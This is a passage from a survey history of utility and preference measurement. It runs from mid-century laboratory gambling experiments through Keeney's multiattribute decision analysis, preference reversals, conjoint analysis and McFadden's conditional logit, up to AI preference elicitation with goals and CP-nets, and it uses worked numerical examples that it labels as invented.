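The experimenters set the utility of losing 4¢ at −1 and of winning 6¢ at +1. They then looked for an amount c such that an even chance of +6¢ or c was as good as losing 4¢ for sure. Since the average of 1 and u(c) must be −1, u(c) = −3. Next they looked for an amount d such that an even chance of d or c was as good as an even chance of +6¢ or −4¢, which gives u(d) = 3. They found the amounts with utilities −5 and +5 in the same way.

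The Stanford subjects hardly ever changed their minds within a session, so Davidson and colleagues could not find an amount at which a subject chose each bet half the time. They attributed this consistency mainly to the simplicity of the bets. Instead, they raised or lowered one amount a cent at a time until the subject switched bets, and recorded the amounts just before and after the switch. The range between these two amounts widens with each successive measurement because each amount depends on the ones before it. The table compares two subjects with someone who values every cent equally.

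| Utility | Every cent equal | Subject 1 | Subject 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −24¢ | −18 to −15¢ | −35 to −29¢ |
| −3 | −14¢ | −11 to −10¢ | −12 to −11¢ |
| −1 (fixed) | −4¢ | −4¢ | −4¢ |
| 1 (fixed) | 6¢ | 6¢ | 6¢ |
| 3 | 16¢ | 11 to 12¢ | 16 to 18¢ |
| 5 | 26¢ | 14 to 18¢ | 43 to 50¢ |

For Subject 1, an extra cent won or lost outside the middle range mattered nearly twice as much as a cent within it. Subject 9 cared less about each extra cent as prizes grew, and needed almost 30¢ more to get from a utility of 3 to 5.

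The experimenters then recalculated some of the amounts from new gambles and checked whether the new brackets contained the old ones. The method made no allowance for error, so it could not measure the utility of a subject who failed any check. Fifteen of the nineteen subjects passed, and twelve of those had nonlinear utility curves. Of the four who failed, two had not really wanted to gamble with their pay, and two were tense and knew that they were choosing erratically.

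This is decent evidence that some people's choices fit a cardinal scale, but the test was easier to pass than it sounds. Wide brackets are hard to contradict, and for a third of the subjects the experimenters first had to shift the value of c to allow for a taste or distaste for gambling. The retest results are perhaps more impressive. Davidson and colleagues measured eight subjects again after a few days to several weeks, and seven gave substantially the same answers, including three who reproduced their earlier results exactly.

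### Allowing for inconsistency

A method that discards anyone who makes a mistake is of little use outside a laboratory. Davidson and Marschak (1958) pointed out in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* that people do not always repeat a choice when they face the same options again, and that most economic theory ignored this. The Stanford method was also limited because it had to search for outcomes with the right utilities, which is possible with amounts in cents but not with a fixed list of objects.

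Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, addressed both problems. Their subjects were music students who chose between gambles on long-playing records, such as an even chance of Bach or Ives against an even chance of Weber or Beethoven. A student who picks the gamble on x or y over the gamble on z or w supplies an inequality:

u(x) + u(y) ≥ u(z) + u(w)

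Six records give 35 such choices that the student's ranking of the records does not already settle. The 35 inequalities rarely have a solution, because a few answers usually contradict the rest. Davidson and Suppes therefore added a quantity θ to the chosen side of every inequality. They fixed the smallest gap between neighboring records at 1 and used linear programming, a standard method for minimizing a quantity subject to linear inequalities, to find the smallest θ that made a solution possible. They interpreted θ as a threshold. The student should always pick the better of two gambles that differ by more than θ, but may pick either when the difference is smaller.

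Seven students completed three sessions. Utilities from the first two sessions gave clear predictions for 188 of the 385 choices in the third, and 133 of those predictions (71%) were right. Predictions from the students' rankings alone covered 136 choices and were right for 90 of them (66%). The advantage of the utilities is small, but it counts for something because Davidson and Suppes had deliberately picked difficult choices. They also acknowledged that, unlike in the dice experiment, any set of answers, however inconsistent, yields a utility function if θ is big enough, so the function means little until it has correctly predicted some choices.

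The threshold also allowed absurd choices. Suppes and Walsh (1959), in *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility*, gave an example in which 50¢, 45¢, −45¢ and −50¢ have utilities of 49, 46, −47 and −51, and the threshold θ is 8. The utilities in a gamble on +50¢ or −45¢ add up to 2, and those in a gamble on +45¢ or −50¢ add up to −5. The difference of 7 is below the threshold, so the model allows a person to choose the second gamble, which pays 5¢ less whatever the die shows. Suppes and Walsh replaced the added constant with a factor that multiplies differences in utility, which rules out such choices.

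They tested the new model on eight sailors, in four sessions each. Its utilities, without the factor, predicted 306 of 560 choices correctly and 222 incorrectly, with 32 ties. Valuing every cent equally gave 257 correct predictions, 191 incorrect and 112 ties. Excluding ties, the utility model was right 58% of the time and the equal-value model 57%, so for stakes of less than half a dollar, measuring utility added very little predictive power. Suppes and Walsh (1957), in an earlier report on the same experiment, found the utility model's advantage statistically significant but attributed it mainly to one sailor.

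In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak introduced a quicker procedure, in which each question yields a number instead of a choice. A person who owns a gamble names the lowest price at which they would sell it. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the person sells at the offer, and otherwise they play the gamble. Naming too high a price risks missing an offer worth more than the gamble, and naming too low a price risks selling for less than the gamble is worth, so someone who satisfies the axioms does best by naming their true lowest price. With the utilities of 0¢ and 100¢ set at 0 and 1, a person who asks 40¢ for an even chance of 100¢ has u(40¢) = 0.5. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak tested only two Yale students. Moscati reports that the students' answers became more consistent with the theory as they got used to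 the task.

### From the laboratory to the client

Economists mostly lost interest in these experiments during the 1960s. Critics had doubted that results from gambles for pennies would apply to larger stakes, and Suppes agreed that researchers should measure utility where people were making important decisions. In 1961 he predicted that operations researchers in government and industry would soon do so. Moscati judges that the prediction failed. This seems right for experiments meant to test the theory, but decision analysts were beginning to ask managers, doctors and officials very similar questions to advise them.

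*Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) divides decision analysis as described by the Harvard decision theorist Howard Raiffa into four steps: structure the problem, quantify the uncertainties, quantify the decision maker's preferences, and evaluate the alternatives. Engineers and statisticians already had ways to estimate what might happen. Keeney thought preferences were the weakest part because real decisions usually involve several conflicting objectives. For example, a cheap airport site may be noisy and a quiet one may be far from the city, but nobody can answer questions about every combination of cost, noise and distance.

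The analyst can avoid this problem if the preferences turn out to have a simpler structure. To find out, the analyst first lists the decision maker's objectives and picks a measurable *attribute* for each. For the owner of the delivery robot, who cannot say how to weigh late parcels against damage, the attributes might be the average delivery time, from 20 minutes at best to 60 at worst, and the monthly repair bill, from $0 to $1,000. The answers that follow are invented.

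To test whether the attributes are independent, the analyst fixes the repair bill at $0 and asks which certain delivery time would be as good as an even chance of 20 or 60 minutes. The owner says 45. The analyst raises the repair bill to $1,000, asks again, and gets the same answer. If this also holds for other gambles on delivery time, delivery time is *utility independent* of repairs. The analyst then tests whether repairs are utility independent of delivery time. With three or more attributes, the analyst must also check *preferential independence*, which requires that the trade-offs between two attributes not depend on the levels of the others.

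**Assessing each attribute separately.** A sure thing that is as good as a gamble is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*. The owner has already given one, 45 minutes, which has a utility of 0.5 when 20 minutes has a utility of 1 and 60 minutes a utility of 0. The analyst could also use the standard gamble and vary the probability. If the owner is indifferent between a certain repair bill of $300 and a gamble with an 80% chance of $0 and a 20% chance of $1,000, a $300 bill has a utility of 0.8. After a few more questions, the analyst has enough points to draw each curve.

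**Finding the scaling constants.** The curves show how good 45 minutes is relative to 20 and 60, but not how much delivery time matters relative to repairs. To find that out, the analyst asks the owner to compare a robot that has the best delivery time and the worst repair bill with a gamble between a robot that is best on both and one that is worst on both. The owner finds the two options equally good when the chance of getting the best on both is 0.5. For a robot with the worst delivery time and the best repair bill, the owner answers 0.3.

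**Combining them.** If each attribute is utility independent of the other, the overall utility has to take the form

u = 0.5 u_T + 0.3 u_R + c u_T u_R

where u_T and u_R are the utilities of the delivery time and the repair bill. The best of both must have a utility of 1, so 0.5 + 0.3 + c = 1 and c = 0.2.

This interaction term affects which gambles the owner prefers. One gamble gives an even chance of the robot that is best on both attributes or the robot that is worst on both. Another gives an even chance of either mixed robot. Both gambles offer a 50% chance of the best delivery time and a 50% chance of the best repair bill, so an additive function, which has no interaction term, would rate them as equal. With the interaction term, the first gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second only (0.5 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.4, so this owner would rather risk two bad results than be certain of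 one.

Now suppose the robot can deliver by the stairs in 20 minutes, with an even chance of a $0 or $1,000 repair bill, or by the ramp in 45 minutes, with no repairs.

- Stairs: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
- Ramp: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.65

The stairs score higher. An analyst would then vary the numbers to see whether this result holds. If the scaling constants were swapped, to 0.3 for delivery time and 0.5 for repairs, the ramp would score higher, with 0.75 to the stairs' 0.65.

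For n attributes the multiplicative form is

1 + ku = (1 + k k₁u₁)(1 + k k₂u₂) … (1 + k kₙuₙ)

where the kᵢ are the scaling constants. Setting every utility to 1 determines k, which in the example is 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.3), or about 1.33. If the constants add up to exactly 1, the function is additive instead. Under Keeney's conditions one of these two forms must hold, so n curves and n constants are enough, and no question requires the decision maker to trade off more than two attributes at once. Keeney considered these the practical forms for problems with more than about four attributes, even where independence holds only approximately.

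Analysts used the approach on varied problems. For his dissertation, Keeney assessed how the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts weighed shortages against blood going out of date. In another study that Keeney describes, Douwe Yntema and Laura Klem asked twenty Air Force pilots how safe it was to land with various combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. Yntema and Klem then compared each pilot's utility function with his direct choices within forty pairs of situations, and judged the agreement satisfactory.

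### An engineering firm's objectives

Woodward-Clyde Consultants was a group of American engineering firms that designed earth dams and chose sites for nuclear power plants, with fees of about $25 million in 1973. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes how its planning committee tried to put numbers on its objectives. The executives wanted to see in quantitative terms where they disagreed and to come up with better policies, though they had no particular decision to make.

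The committee began on its own in 1972. It broke down the firm's stated purpose, to help employees achieve their personal, professional and financial goals, into twelve attributes. Half the weight went to financial growth and half to professional capabilities. The range of services got a weight of 0.15, relevant experience 0.125, retained earnings 0.12 and formal training 0.075. For each attribute the committee multiplied the weight by the gap between the present state and the desired one, and so found where the firm most needed to improve.

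Keeney, whom the firm had hired as a consultant, and Keshavan Nair, an executive on the committee, found several faults in this scheme. The most instructive was that the committee had assigned weights without considering the range of each attribute. The robot owner's weight of 0.3 for repairs applies to the difference between a $0 bill and a $1,000 bill. If the worst possible bill were $200, the same preferences would require a smaller weight. A statement that earnings are more important than training therefore has no clear meaning until somebody says how much of each is at stake. The committee's function also did not account for risk, so it could not evaluate policies with uncertain results.

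Keeney and Nair went through the attributes one at a time and asked whether there was a better measure. For formal training, the committee had counted a bachelor's degree as 1, a master's as 2 and a doctorate as 3, and had set the ideal average at 2.25. That target seemed too high once it was clear that if a quarter of the professional staff had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need doctorates. Keeney and Nair drew up a table of the mixtures of degrees that would produce each average, so that executives could compare actual staffs instead of abstract numbers.

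The independence tests led to more changes. While considering trade-offs that involved the firm's ability to attract investment from its shareholders, the committee realized that retained earnings and employees' pay already covered this ability, and dropped it from the list. The final utility function had ten attributes. Keeney and Nair first assessed the function for Nair himself, and Nair then questioned other members of the committee.

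### When the question changes the answer

The early experimenters knew that people misjudge odds, enjoy gambling and change their minds. Moscati observes that Davidson and colleagues studied these effects mainly to neutralize them. From around 1970 some psychologists studied them for their own sake, and their results cast doubt on whether people had a fixed utility function to measure.

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment in which 173 students compared pairs of bets like this one:

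- **Safer bet:** a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1
- **Riskier bet:** a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2

Their expected values are almost identical, $3.95 and $3.94. The students chose one bet from each pair, and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. Under expected utility theory, people should put a higher price on the bet they choose. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Random mistakes would produce such reversals in both directions, yet 144 students never priced the safer bet higher after choosing the riskier one.

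The bets in this experiment were imaginary, but Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern at a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers played with their own money and named selling prices under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rules. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that weak incentives or confusion might explain the effect, but in 1979 they could not eliminate it. Anyone who reverses preferences this way is open to a money pump, in which a trader sells them the riskier bet at their high price, swaps it for the safer one, and buys that back at their low price. Moscati credits Davidson, Suppes and the logician J. C. C. McKinsey with bringing the money pump argument into decision analysis in 1955.

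For some time it was unclear whether the reversals came from the choices or the prices. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two by adding a sure sum between a person's two prices and asking the person to choose between that sum and each bet. The choices themselves formed a cycle in only about a tenth of the reversals. In most reversals, people chose the sure sum over the riskier bet, even though they had put a higher price on the bet. They had overpriced it, probably because a price is an amount of money and so draws attention to the amounts a bet might pay. This is awkward for decision analysts because a selling price is a certainty equivalent, one of their standard tools.

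The other standard method, which fixes the sure amount and varies the odds, often gives a different result. Suppose Ana says that an even chance of $100 or nothing is as good as $40 for sure, so that u($40) = 0.5. If the analyst then asks what chance of $100 would be as good as a sure $40, she should say 50%. In the 1980s John Hershey, Howard Kunreuther and Paul Schoemaker found that the two methods disagree systematically. For gains, people tended to demand better odds than their certainty equivalents implied. If Ana says 65%, then $40 has a utility of 0.65, and she looks more averse to risk than her first answer suggested. Hershey and Schoemaker suggested that people treat a fixed sure amount as something they already have, so they see the gamble as a chance to gain $60 or lose $40 and give the possible loss extra weight. Mosteller and Nogee had chosen to vary the money because it was more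 familiar, but that choice may also have changed the shape of their utility curves.

Slovic drew a more radical conclusion from such results. He argued that people often have no ready preference among unfamiliar or complicated options and construct one when asked, whereas elicitation seems to assume that the preference already exists. How they construct it depends on the question. Someone choosing between options may look for a reason to reject one, while someone naming a price may start from the largest payoff and adjust downward. If so, the two answers are not noisy measurements of the same quantity, and averaging them would not necessarily bring an analyst closer to the truth.

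Decision analysts could accept much of this. They had never expected a client to arrive with a finished utility function, and they saw the questions as a way of helping the client form one. To that end, the analyst in Keeney's procedure verifies each assumption with the decision maker, tests the answers for consistency, and goes back over any that conflict. At Woodward-Clyde, the committee's target of 2.25 degrees was a poor record of its preferences because nobody had yet thought about what such a staff would look like. The discussion helped the committee form a considered preference more than it distorted an existing one.

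The reply works better for contradictions that the client can see and resolve. If Ana hears that her answers imply both 0.5 and 0.65, she can reconsider and may decide that one of them is a mistake. But an analyst who uses only certainty equivalents may never find the discrepancy, and one who uses only the standard gamble may get a different curve that passes that method's checks just as well. Even when the analyst uses both methods, consistency alone does not show which answer Ana should change. She has to decide, and the analyst's explanation of the conflict may influence her choice.

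## Conjoint analysis and choice modeling, 1964 to 2005

Market researchers needed a short survey that ordinary buyers could answer. A decision analyst can spend days with one executive and go back over answers that conflict, but a company cannot do that with a million customers, and few shoppers would sit through questions about gambles on everyday products. Researchers instead asked people to judge whole products, then worked out statistically how much each feature had contributed to the judgments. Green, Krieger and Wind (2001), in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, report thousands of applications of this method, known as conjoint analysis, from toll roads to ulcer drugs.

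### Equal steps without gambles

The theory came from Luce, who had proposed the choice axiom, and the statistician John Tukey. In 1920 the physicist Norman Campbell had argued that people can measure length and weight perfectly because they can physically add them, for example by laying two rods end to end. Satisfactions cannot be physically added. According to *Fundamental Measurement*, Luce and Tukey saw in 1964 that measurement does not require physical addition, and that ranking combinations of two quantities is enough. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, give the example of momentum, which depends on both mass and velocity.

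Suppose Ana ranks delivery services that differ only in time and price. She is indifferent between 60 minutes for $3 and 45 minutes for $5. She is also indifferent between 45 minutes for $3 and 30 minutes for $5. If her utility is the sum of a part for time, u, and a part for price, v, then

u(45) − u(60) = v($3) − v($5) = u(30) − u(45)

So Ana values the first quarter of an hour saved exactly as much as the second. Her rankings alone, without any probabilities, are enough to measure the gaps between her utilities. An analyst could measure them in finer steps by using a smaller difference in price. The resulting scale, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

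This works only if the sum is a correct description of Ana's preferences, and Luce and Tukey's axioms make that testable. The most important one is *double cancellation*. Suppose Ana prefers 30 minutes for $5 to 45 minutes for $3, and 45 minutes for $7 to 60 minutes for $5. Written as sums, these are two inequalities:

u(30) + v($5) > u(45) + v($3)
u(45) + v($7) > u(60) + v($5)

Adding the two inequalities cancels u(45) and v($5), which leaves the requirement that Ana prefer 30 minutes for $7 to 60 minutes for $3. If she doesn't, no additive scale fits her preferences. The other main axioms require that some change in price can offset any change in time, and that enough equal steps will cover any gap.

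### From axioms to a survey

Paul Green, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, and Vithala Rao brought the idea into market research in 1971. They had been drawing maps that placed products close together if consumers thought them similar. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Green (1986) recalled their excitement at finding a complement to these maps, which were better for diagnosis than for prediction. A map might show that drivers thought a car wasn't sporty enough, but the manufacturer still had to guess which part to change. A conjoint study instead starts from features the company controls.

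Green and Rao's early work used a program by the psychometrician Joseph Kruskal to estimate *part-worths*, the utilities that each level of each attribute adds. The program searched for the part-worths whose sums best reproduced a person's ranking. Analysts soon found that they could ask for ratings instead and fit them by ordinary regression. Market researchers mostly stopped using Luce and Tukey's axioms. They usually assumed that part-worths add up and judged the assumption by its predictions, which was practical but gave up the theory's main benefit. In 1978 Green and V. Srinivasan reviewed the analyst's choices at each stage, and Green later wrote that the method matured with that review.

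An invented study shows the stages. A delivery company picks three attributes with two levels each: time (60 or 30 minutes), price ($6 or $3) and live tracking (no or yes). These combine into eight possible services, or *profiles*, but Ana, a respondent, rates only four, from 0 to 100.

| Profile | Time | Price | Tracking | Ana's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 min | $6 | No | 10 |
| 2 | 60 min | $3 | Yes | 50 |
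| 3 | 30 min | $6 | Yes | 60 |
| 4 | 30 min | $3 | No | 80 |

The four form an *orthogonal design*. Each delivery time appears once with each price, and the other pairs of attributes are balanced in the same way, so when the analyst compares averages for one attribute, the effects of the other two cancel. The two fast services average 70 and the two slow ones 30, so the part-worth of speed is 40. In the same way, the lower price is worth 30 and tracking 10. Ana has never rated a fast, cheap service with tracking, but the analyst can predict her rating by adding these part-worths to a baseline of 10, which gives 10 + 40 + 30 + 10 = 90. If $3 is worth 30 points, she would pay about $4 for the faster delivery and $1 for tracking.

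Using half the profiles can make the estimates wrong. If Ana gave a bonus of 10 points to any service that is both fast and cheap, profile 4 would rise to 90 and the estimate for tracking would fall to 5. An analyst could not detect the mistake from her answers, because four estimated numbers can always fit four ratings exactly.

Reducing the number of profiles matters much more in real studies. Green and colleagues describe a study of credit cards with 12 attributes and 35 levels in total, which make 186,624 possible cards. A design with 64 profiles was enough to estimate every part-worth, and each respondent rated only eight. Eight ratings could not determine one person's part-worths, because 35 levels in 12 attributes leave 23 differences to estimate. The researchers therefore used a *hybrid* method, in which people also say directly how desirable each level is and how much each attribute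 matters.

The last stage is to simulate a market. Suppose one company offers 30 minutes for $6 and another 60 minutes for $3, both with tracking. Ana's utilities are 60 and 50. A simple simulator gives her to the fast service outright. A logistic one allows for noise:

P(fast) = 1 / (1 + e^−(60 − 50)/s)

With s = 10 she picks the fast service 73% of the time, and with s = 20 only 62%. Her choices determine s but her ratings do not, because ratings don't record how often she would change her mind. This is one reason to collect choices instead of ratings.

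### Commuters and the conditional logit

The economist Daniel McFadden had meanwhile been studying the choices people make in real life. Transport planners around 1970 used gravity models, which predicted the traffic between two zones of a city from their sizes and the travel time between them. These models were little help to a planner who wanted to reroute a bus line. McFadden, who recounts the work in Access Magazine, drew on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to model individual travelers.

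The method appeared in a 1972 working paper by McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, and in print in 1974. Each option i has a list of measured attributes xᵢ, such as cost and travel time. Its utility is a weighted sum of them plus Gumbel noise, the kind that leads to Luce's formula. The probability of choosing i is therefore

P(i) = exp(β·xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(β·xₖ)

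The weights β are the same for every option, and the analyst fits them by maximum likelihood. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with each score computed from the option's features. A planner can therefore use the weights on minutes and dollars to score both the bus and a train that nobody has built, whereas a Bradley–Terry score for the bus applies only to the bus.

In an invented example, the weights are −0.05 per minute and −0.5 per dollar, so a minute is worth 10¢. A 30-minute car trip costs $4 and a 50-minute bus trip costs $2, so both have a utility of −3.5 and each gets half the commuters. A new 40-minute train trip also costs $2, which gives it a utility of −3. The formula then predicts that 45% of commuters will take the train and 27% will take each of the other two.

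McFadden tested such a forecast on San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), then under construction. His team surveyed travelers in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, after the trains had started running. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden forecast 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%.

McFadden admits that the forecast was partly "right for the wrong reasons". The team had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus once BART was open. These errors canceled out, which partly explains the near-perfect match, but the model still did much better than the planners' method.

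A known defect of the formula may partly explain the overestimate of bus use. The ratio P(i)/P(j) depends only on options i and j, a property called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. So in the invented example, the train took the same fraction of riders from the car as from the bus, although a new train probably appeals more to people who already use public transport. This property is Luce's axiom again, with the same problem when options are near-duplicates.

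In the standard example, commuters are split evenly between cars and red buses, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue. Nobody's trip has changed, so half should still drive, with a quarter on each color of bus. But the conditional logit treats the blue bus as a third option with the same utility as the others. It therefore predicts a third of commuters for each option, which means that one in three drivers would switch to the bus because of the paint.

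Hausman and Wise (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the logit's independence of irrelevant alternatives "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model without it. They used normal noise that can be correlated between options. Someone who likes the red bus more than expected then tends to like the blue one more too, so the two buses compete mainly with each other. Thurstone had set this correlation, which he called r, to zero in 1927. With correlated noise, the choice probabilities no longer have a simple formula and become harder to calculate with each added option. The logit remained the usual choice because its independent noise makes it easy to fit, even though that independence leads to wrong predictions about the buses.

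### Choices in place of ratings

Better products usually cost more, so records of real choices make it hard to separate the effect of price from that of quality. They also contain no data on features that nobody sells yet. In 1983 Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth combined McFadden's model with the designed profiles of conjoint analysis. In *choice-based conjoint*, people pick one of several competing products, and the researcher controls which features go together.

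Choosing among products is closer to what shoppers do than rating them is, and it lets the analyst estimate the noise along with the part-worths. It is also a lot of work for respondents relative to the information it yields. Green and colleagues mention surveys with ten or more scenarios, each with eight or more brands, and the analyst learns only which product the respondent chose in each scenario.

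Louviere found a way to get more from each screen in the late 1980s. In *best–worst scaling*, people see a short list and mark both the best and the worst item. Someone who marks A as best and D as worst of four has settled five of the six possible pairs, all but B against C. In one common model, the probability of a particular answer is

P(i best, j worst) = exp(uᵢ − uⱼ) / Σ exp(uₖ − uₗ), with the sum taken over all ordered pairs of different items

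In 1992, Adam Finn and Louviere used best–worst questions to study public worries about food safety. Ratings measure such worries poorly because people can call every danger very important, while a best–worst question forces them to choose. The model assumes that people pick the worst item by the same standard as the best, only reversed. This assumption may fail if, for example, they choose the best by taste and the worst by price.

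### Differences between people

A dozen choices from one person are too few to estimate twenty part-worths for that person. Early choice-based studies therefore pooled all respondents' answers, which can make forecasts badly wrong. Suppose Ana's part-worths for speed and for the lower price are 40 and 30, Ben's are 10 and 60, and Cleo's are 30 and 20. With s = 10, Ana and Cleo each choose the fast service over the cheap one 73% of the time and Ben almost never does, so the fast service gets 49% of their business. But a customer with their average part-worths, 26.7 and 36.7, would choose it only 27% of the time.

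In the mid-1990s Greg Allenby, Peter Lenk and others adopted *hierarchical Bayes* models, which Green and colleagues think was probably the most far-reaching development of the decade. The model has two levels. Each person n has part-worths βₙ, which determine their choices through the logit formula. The βₙ vary across the population, usually following a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. Researchers estimate both levels together, so everyone's answers help to reduce the uncertainty about any one person's part-worths.

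For a single part-worth, the combined estimate is a weighted average of the mean across customers and the estimate from one customer's own answers, at least when the errors are also normal. Erratic answers have a larger standard error and get less weight, which pulls the combined estimate toward the mean. Say tracking is worth 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 across customers, and Dev's own answers give an estimate of 30. If the standard error of Dev's estimate is 20, it gets a weight of 10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2, and the combined estimate is 14. If the standard error is only 5, the weight is 0.8 and the combined estimate is 26.

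Such a model partly repairs the weakness Thurstone had conceded. When each person answers several questions, the analyst can distinguish between a population in which everyone wavers and one in which people are certain but disagree. Separating people also makes the bus problem less severe. Suppose half of commuters choose the car over the red bus 90% of the time and the other half only 10%. When the blue bus arrives, the logit formula applied to each group gives the car 82% of one and 5% of the other, or 44% overall. That is still below the correct 50%, but much closer than the one third predicted when all commuters are pooled.

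The assumption that customers' preferences follow a normal curve is another weakness. If half the customers love tracking and half find it creepy, the model pulls its estimates for people who gave few answers toward a middle position that nobody holds.

### Choosing the next question

Another way to cope with short surveys is to make each question more informative. In Richard Johnson's Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a program from the mid-1980s, people first rated the features directly, then saw pairs of partial products selected using their earlier answers. It became the most widely used commercial conjoint program.

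Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2003), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, approached the problem geometrically. Suppose a survey fixes the value of a refund guarantee at 100 points, and a customer's values for speed and for a lower price each lie between 0 and 100. The possible pairs of values form a square. The customer first chooses speed over the lower price, which removes the half of the square where the lower price is worth more and leaves a triangle. The triangle is longest in the direction in which both values rise together, so the most useful next question cuts across that direction, through the middle. It offers speed and the lower price together against the refund guarantee, and either answer halves the triangle.

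With more features the square becomes a *polyhedron*, a many-sided solid with one dimension for each part-worth. After every answer, the program finds the polyhedron's center and its longest axes. To build a question with four products, it takes the four points where the two longest axes meet the surface, and for each point designs a product that a customer with those part-worths would like. Each choice then removes a large part of the remaining polyhedron. The program chooses questions to shrink the set of possible part-worths, whereas AI researchers had begun to choose questions by whether the answer would change a decision.

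In simulations, the polyhedral questions did well when customers differed a lot and answered fairly accurately. Hierarchical Bayes estimated the part-worths well under all conditions. Toubia and colleagues also ran a web survey in which 354 people chose among executive education programs, shown four at a time, and a university used the results to revise its courses.

The weakness of the polyhedral method is that one careless answer permanently rules out the true part-worths. The questions also make careless answers more likely, because cutting the polyhedron through the middle means offering options that look about equally good. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) acknowledged that polyhedral choice questions had improved accuracy only when response errors were low. In their revised method, each answer shifted probabilities across the polyhedron, so a mistake no longer ruled out any part of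 it completely.

Conjoint researchers were by then also borrowing from machine learning, and Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser credit faster computers and web questionnaires with a renaissance of such methods. Machine learning could have borrowed more from conjoint research in return. Researchers typically fit a reward model, the function that scores a language model's answers, to pairwise choices with a logistic likelihood. Market researchers had been fitting feature weights to choices that way since the 1970s, and had added adaptive questions in the 1980s and a model of how respondents differ in the 1990s. However, they had to list the features themselves, which is feasible for a credit card but much harder for an essay.

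### Stated choices and real purchases

These methods are of little use to a company if people don't buy what they pick in surveys. E-ZPass, the electronic toll system, provides a better test of this than BART, because McFadden's BART forecast relied on how people actually traveled. New Jersey and New York studied E-ZPass in 1992, before drivers there could use it. More than 3,000 people watched an 11-minute video about the system and judged versions that differed in seven attributes. The forecast was that 49% would eventually use it, and seven years later 44% did, according to Green and colleagues.

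This is a good result for a product that respondents had never tried. But Green and Krieger had worked on the study themselves and chose it as an illustration, so we can't tell from it how often such forecasts fail. Their other main example, a study for Courtyard by Marriott, covered about 50 attributes and led to a chain of 450 hotels. This shows that managers found the results useful, though a different hotel design might have sold just as well.

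Experiments that compare hypothetical and real decisions give less favorable results. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies of what people would pay for various goods, and found that the median hypothetical value was 35% above the real one, with a few studies far higher. A uniform exaggeration would matter little to a company that only wants to know which of two features to add. But an experiment in a Chinese restaurant, published the same year by Min Ding, Rajdeep Grewal and John Liechty, suggests that hypothetical answers can also misrepresent which options people prefer. Some diners answered ordinary hypothetical questions about dinner specials, while others knew that they might have to eat and pay for one of their choices. Part-worths from the hypothetical answers correctly predicted the later real choice of about a quarter of diners, compared with nearly half when real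 dinners were at stake.

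## Preference elicitation as an artificial intelligence problem, 1991 to 2010

In the 1990s, AI researchers were building planners, which work out sequences of actions, and assistants for tasks such as booking flights. Both needed to know what a particular person wanted, whereas market researchers could misjudge individual customers as long as the overall forecast was about right. Decision analysts' interviews took too long to repeat for every trip. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 1997) argued that long interviews suit neither low-stakes nor urgent decisions. It proposed asking questions a few at a time, guided by the decision at hand, and identified cases in which a program can reject a plan without knowing the whole utility function.

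### Goals as preferences

Planning programs already represented what a user wanted as a goal, which is a condition that the final state should meet, and searched for actions that would bring it about. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, argued that goals were too crude, because a program given only a goal has no basis for choosing between two plans that both achieve it, or for deciding what to do when no plan can. Their example was a hungry monkey with the goal of having bananas. The goal leaves out how long the monkey waits, how good the bananas are and whether it slips on a peel along the way.

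Wellman and Doyle defined goals in terms of preferences. A condition is a goal if, whenever two outcomes differ only in whether it holds, the agent likes the outcome where it holds at least as much as the other. A monkey can therefore have bananas as a goal and still prefer going hungry to getting bananas but breaking its leg.

Under this definition, whether something is a goal can depend on how the planner describes the world. Suppose a man likes to wear a raincoat in the rain but not on dry days. Neither wearing the raincoat nor leaving it at home is a goal, because his preference reverses with the weather. But with an unusual choice of attributes, only rainy outcomes are left to compare, and wearing the raincoat becomes a goal. Wellman and Doyle suggested looking for a more basic goal, such as staying dry, or stating a goal that applies only when it rains.

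Goals also don't determine how to resolve most conflicts. If the robot's owner wants parcels to arrive by noon and without scratches, those two goals don't specify whether a late parcel is worse than a scratched one. Even the common planning technique of splitting a goal into parts can fail, since someone who wants a pair of shoes may have no use for the left one alone.

People also revise their goals. Doyle and Thomason (1999), in *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory*, describe a client who tells a planning expert that he wants to retire at 60, partly because he is uneasy about his health. They expect a good adviser to explore plans for retiring at 60, but also be willing to challenge that goal. A program that treats the client's opening remark as a complete specification can't challenge the goal.

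### CP-nets

In 1999, Craig Boutilier, Ronen Brafman, Holger Hoos and David Poole introduced the *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, a compact way to write down conditional preferences. They published a fuller account with Carmel Domshlak in 2004. In a CP-net, each attribute is a node, and an arrow runs from one attribute to another if the preference about the second depends on the value of the first. Each node has a table of preferences that hold all else being equal.

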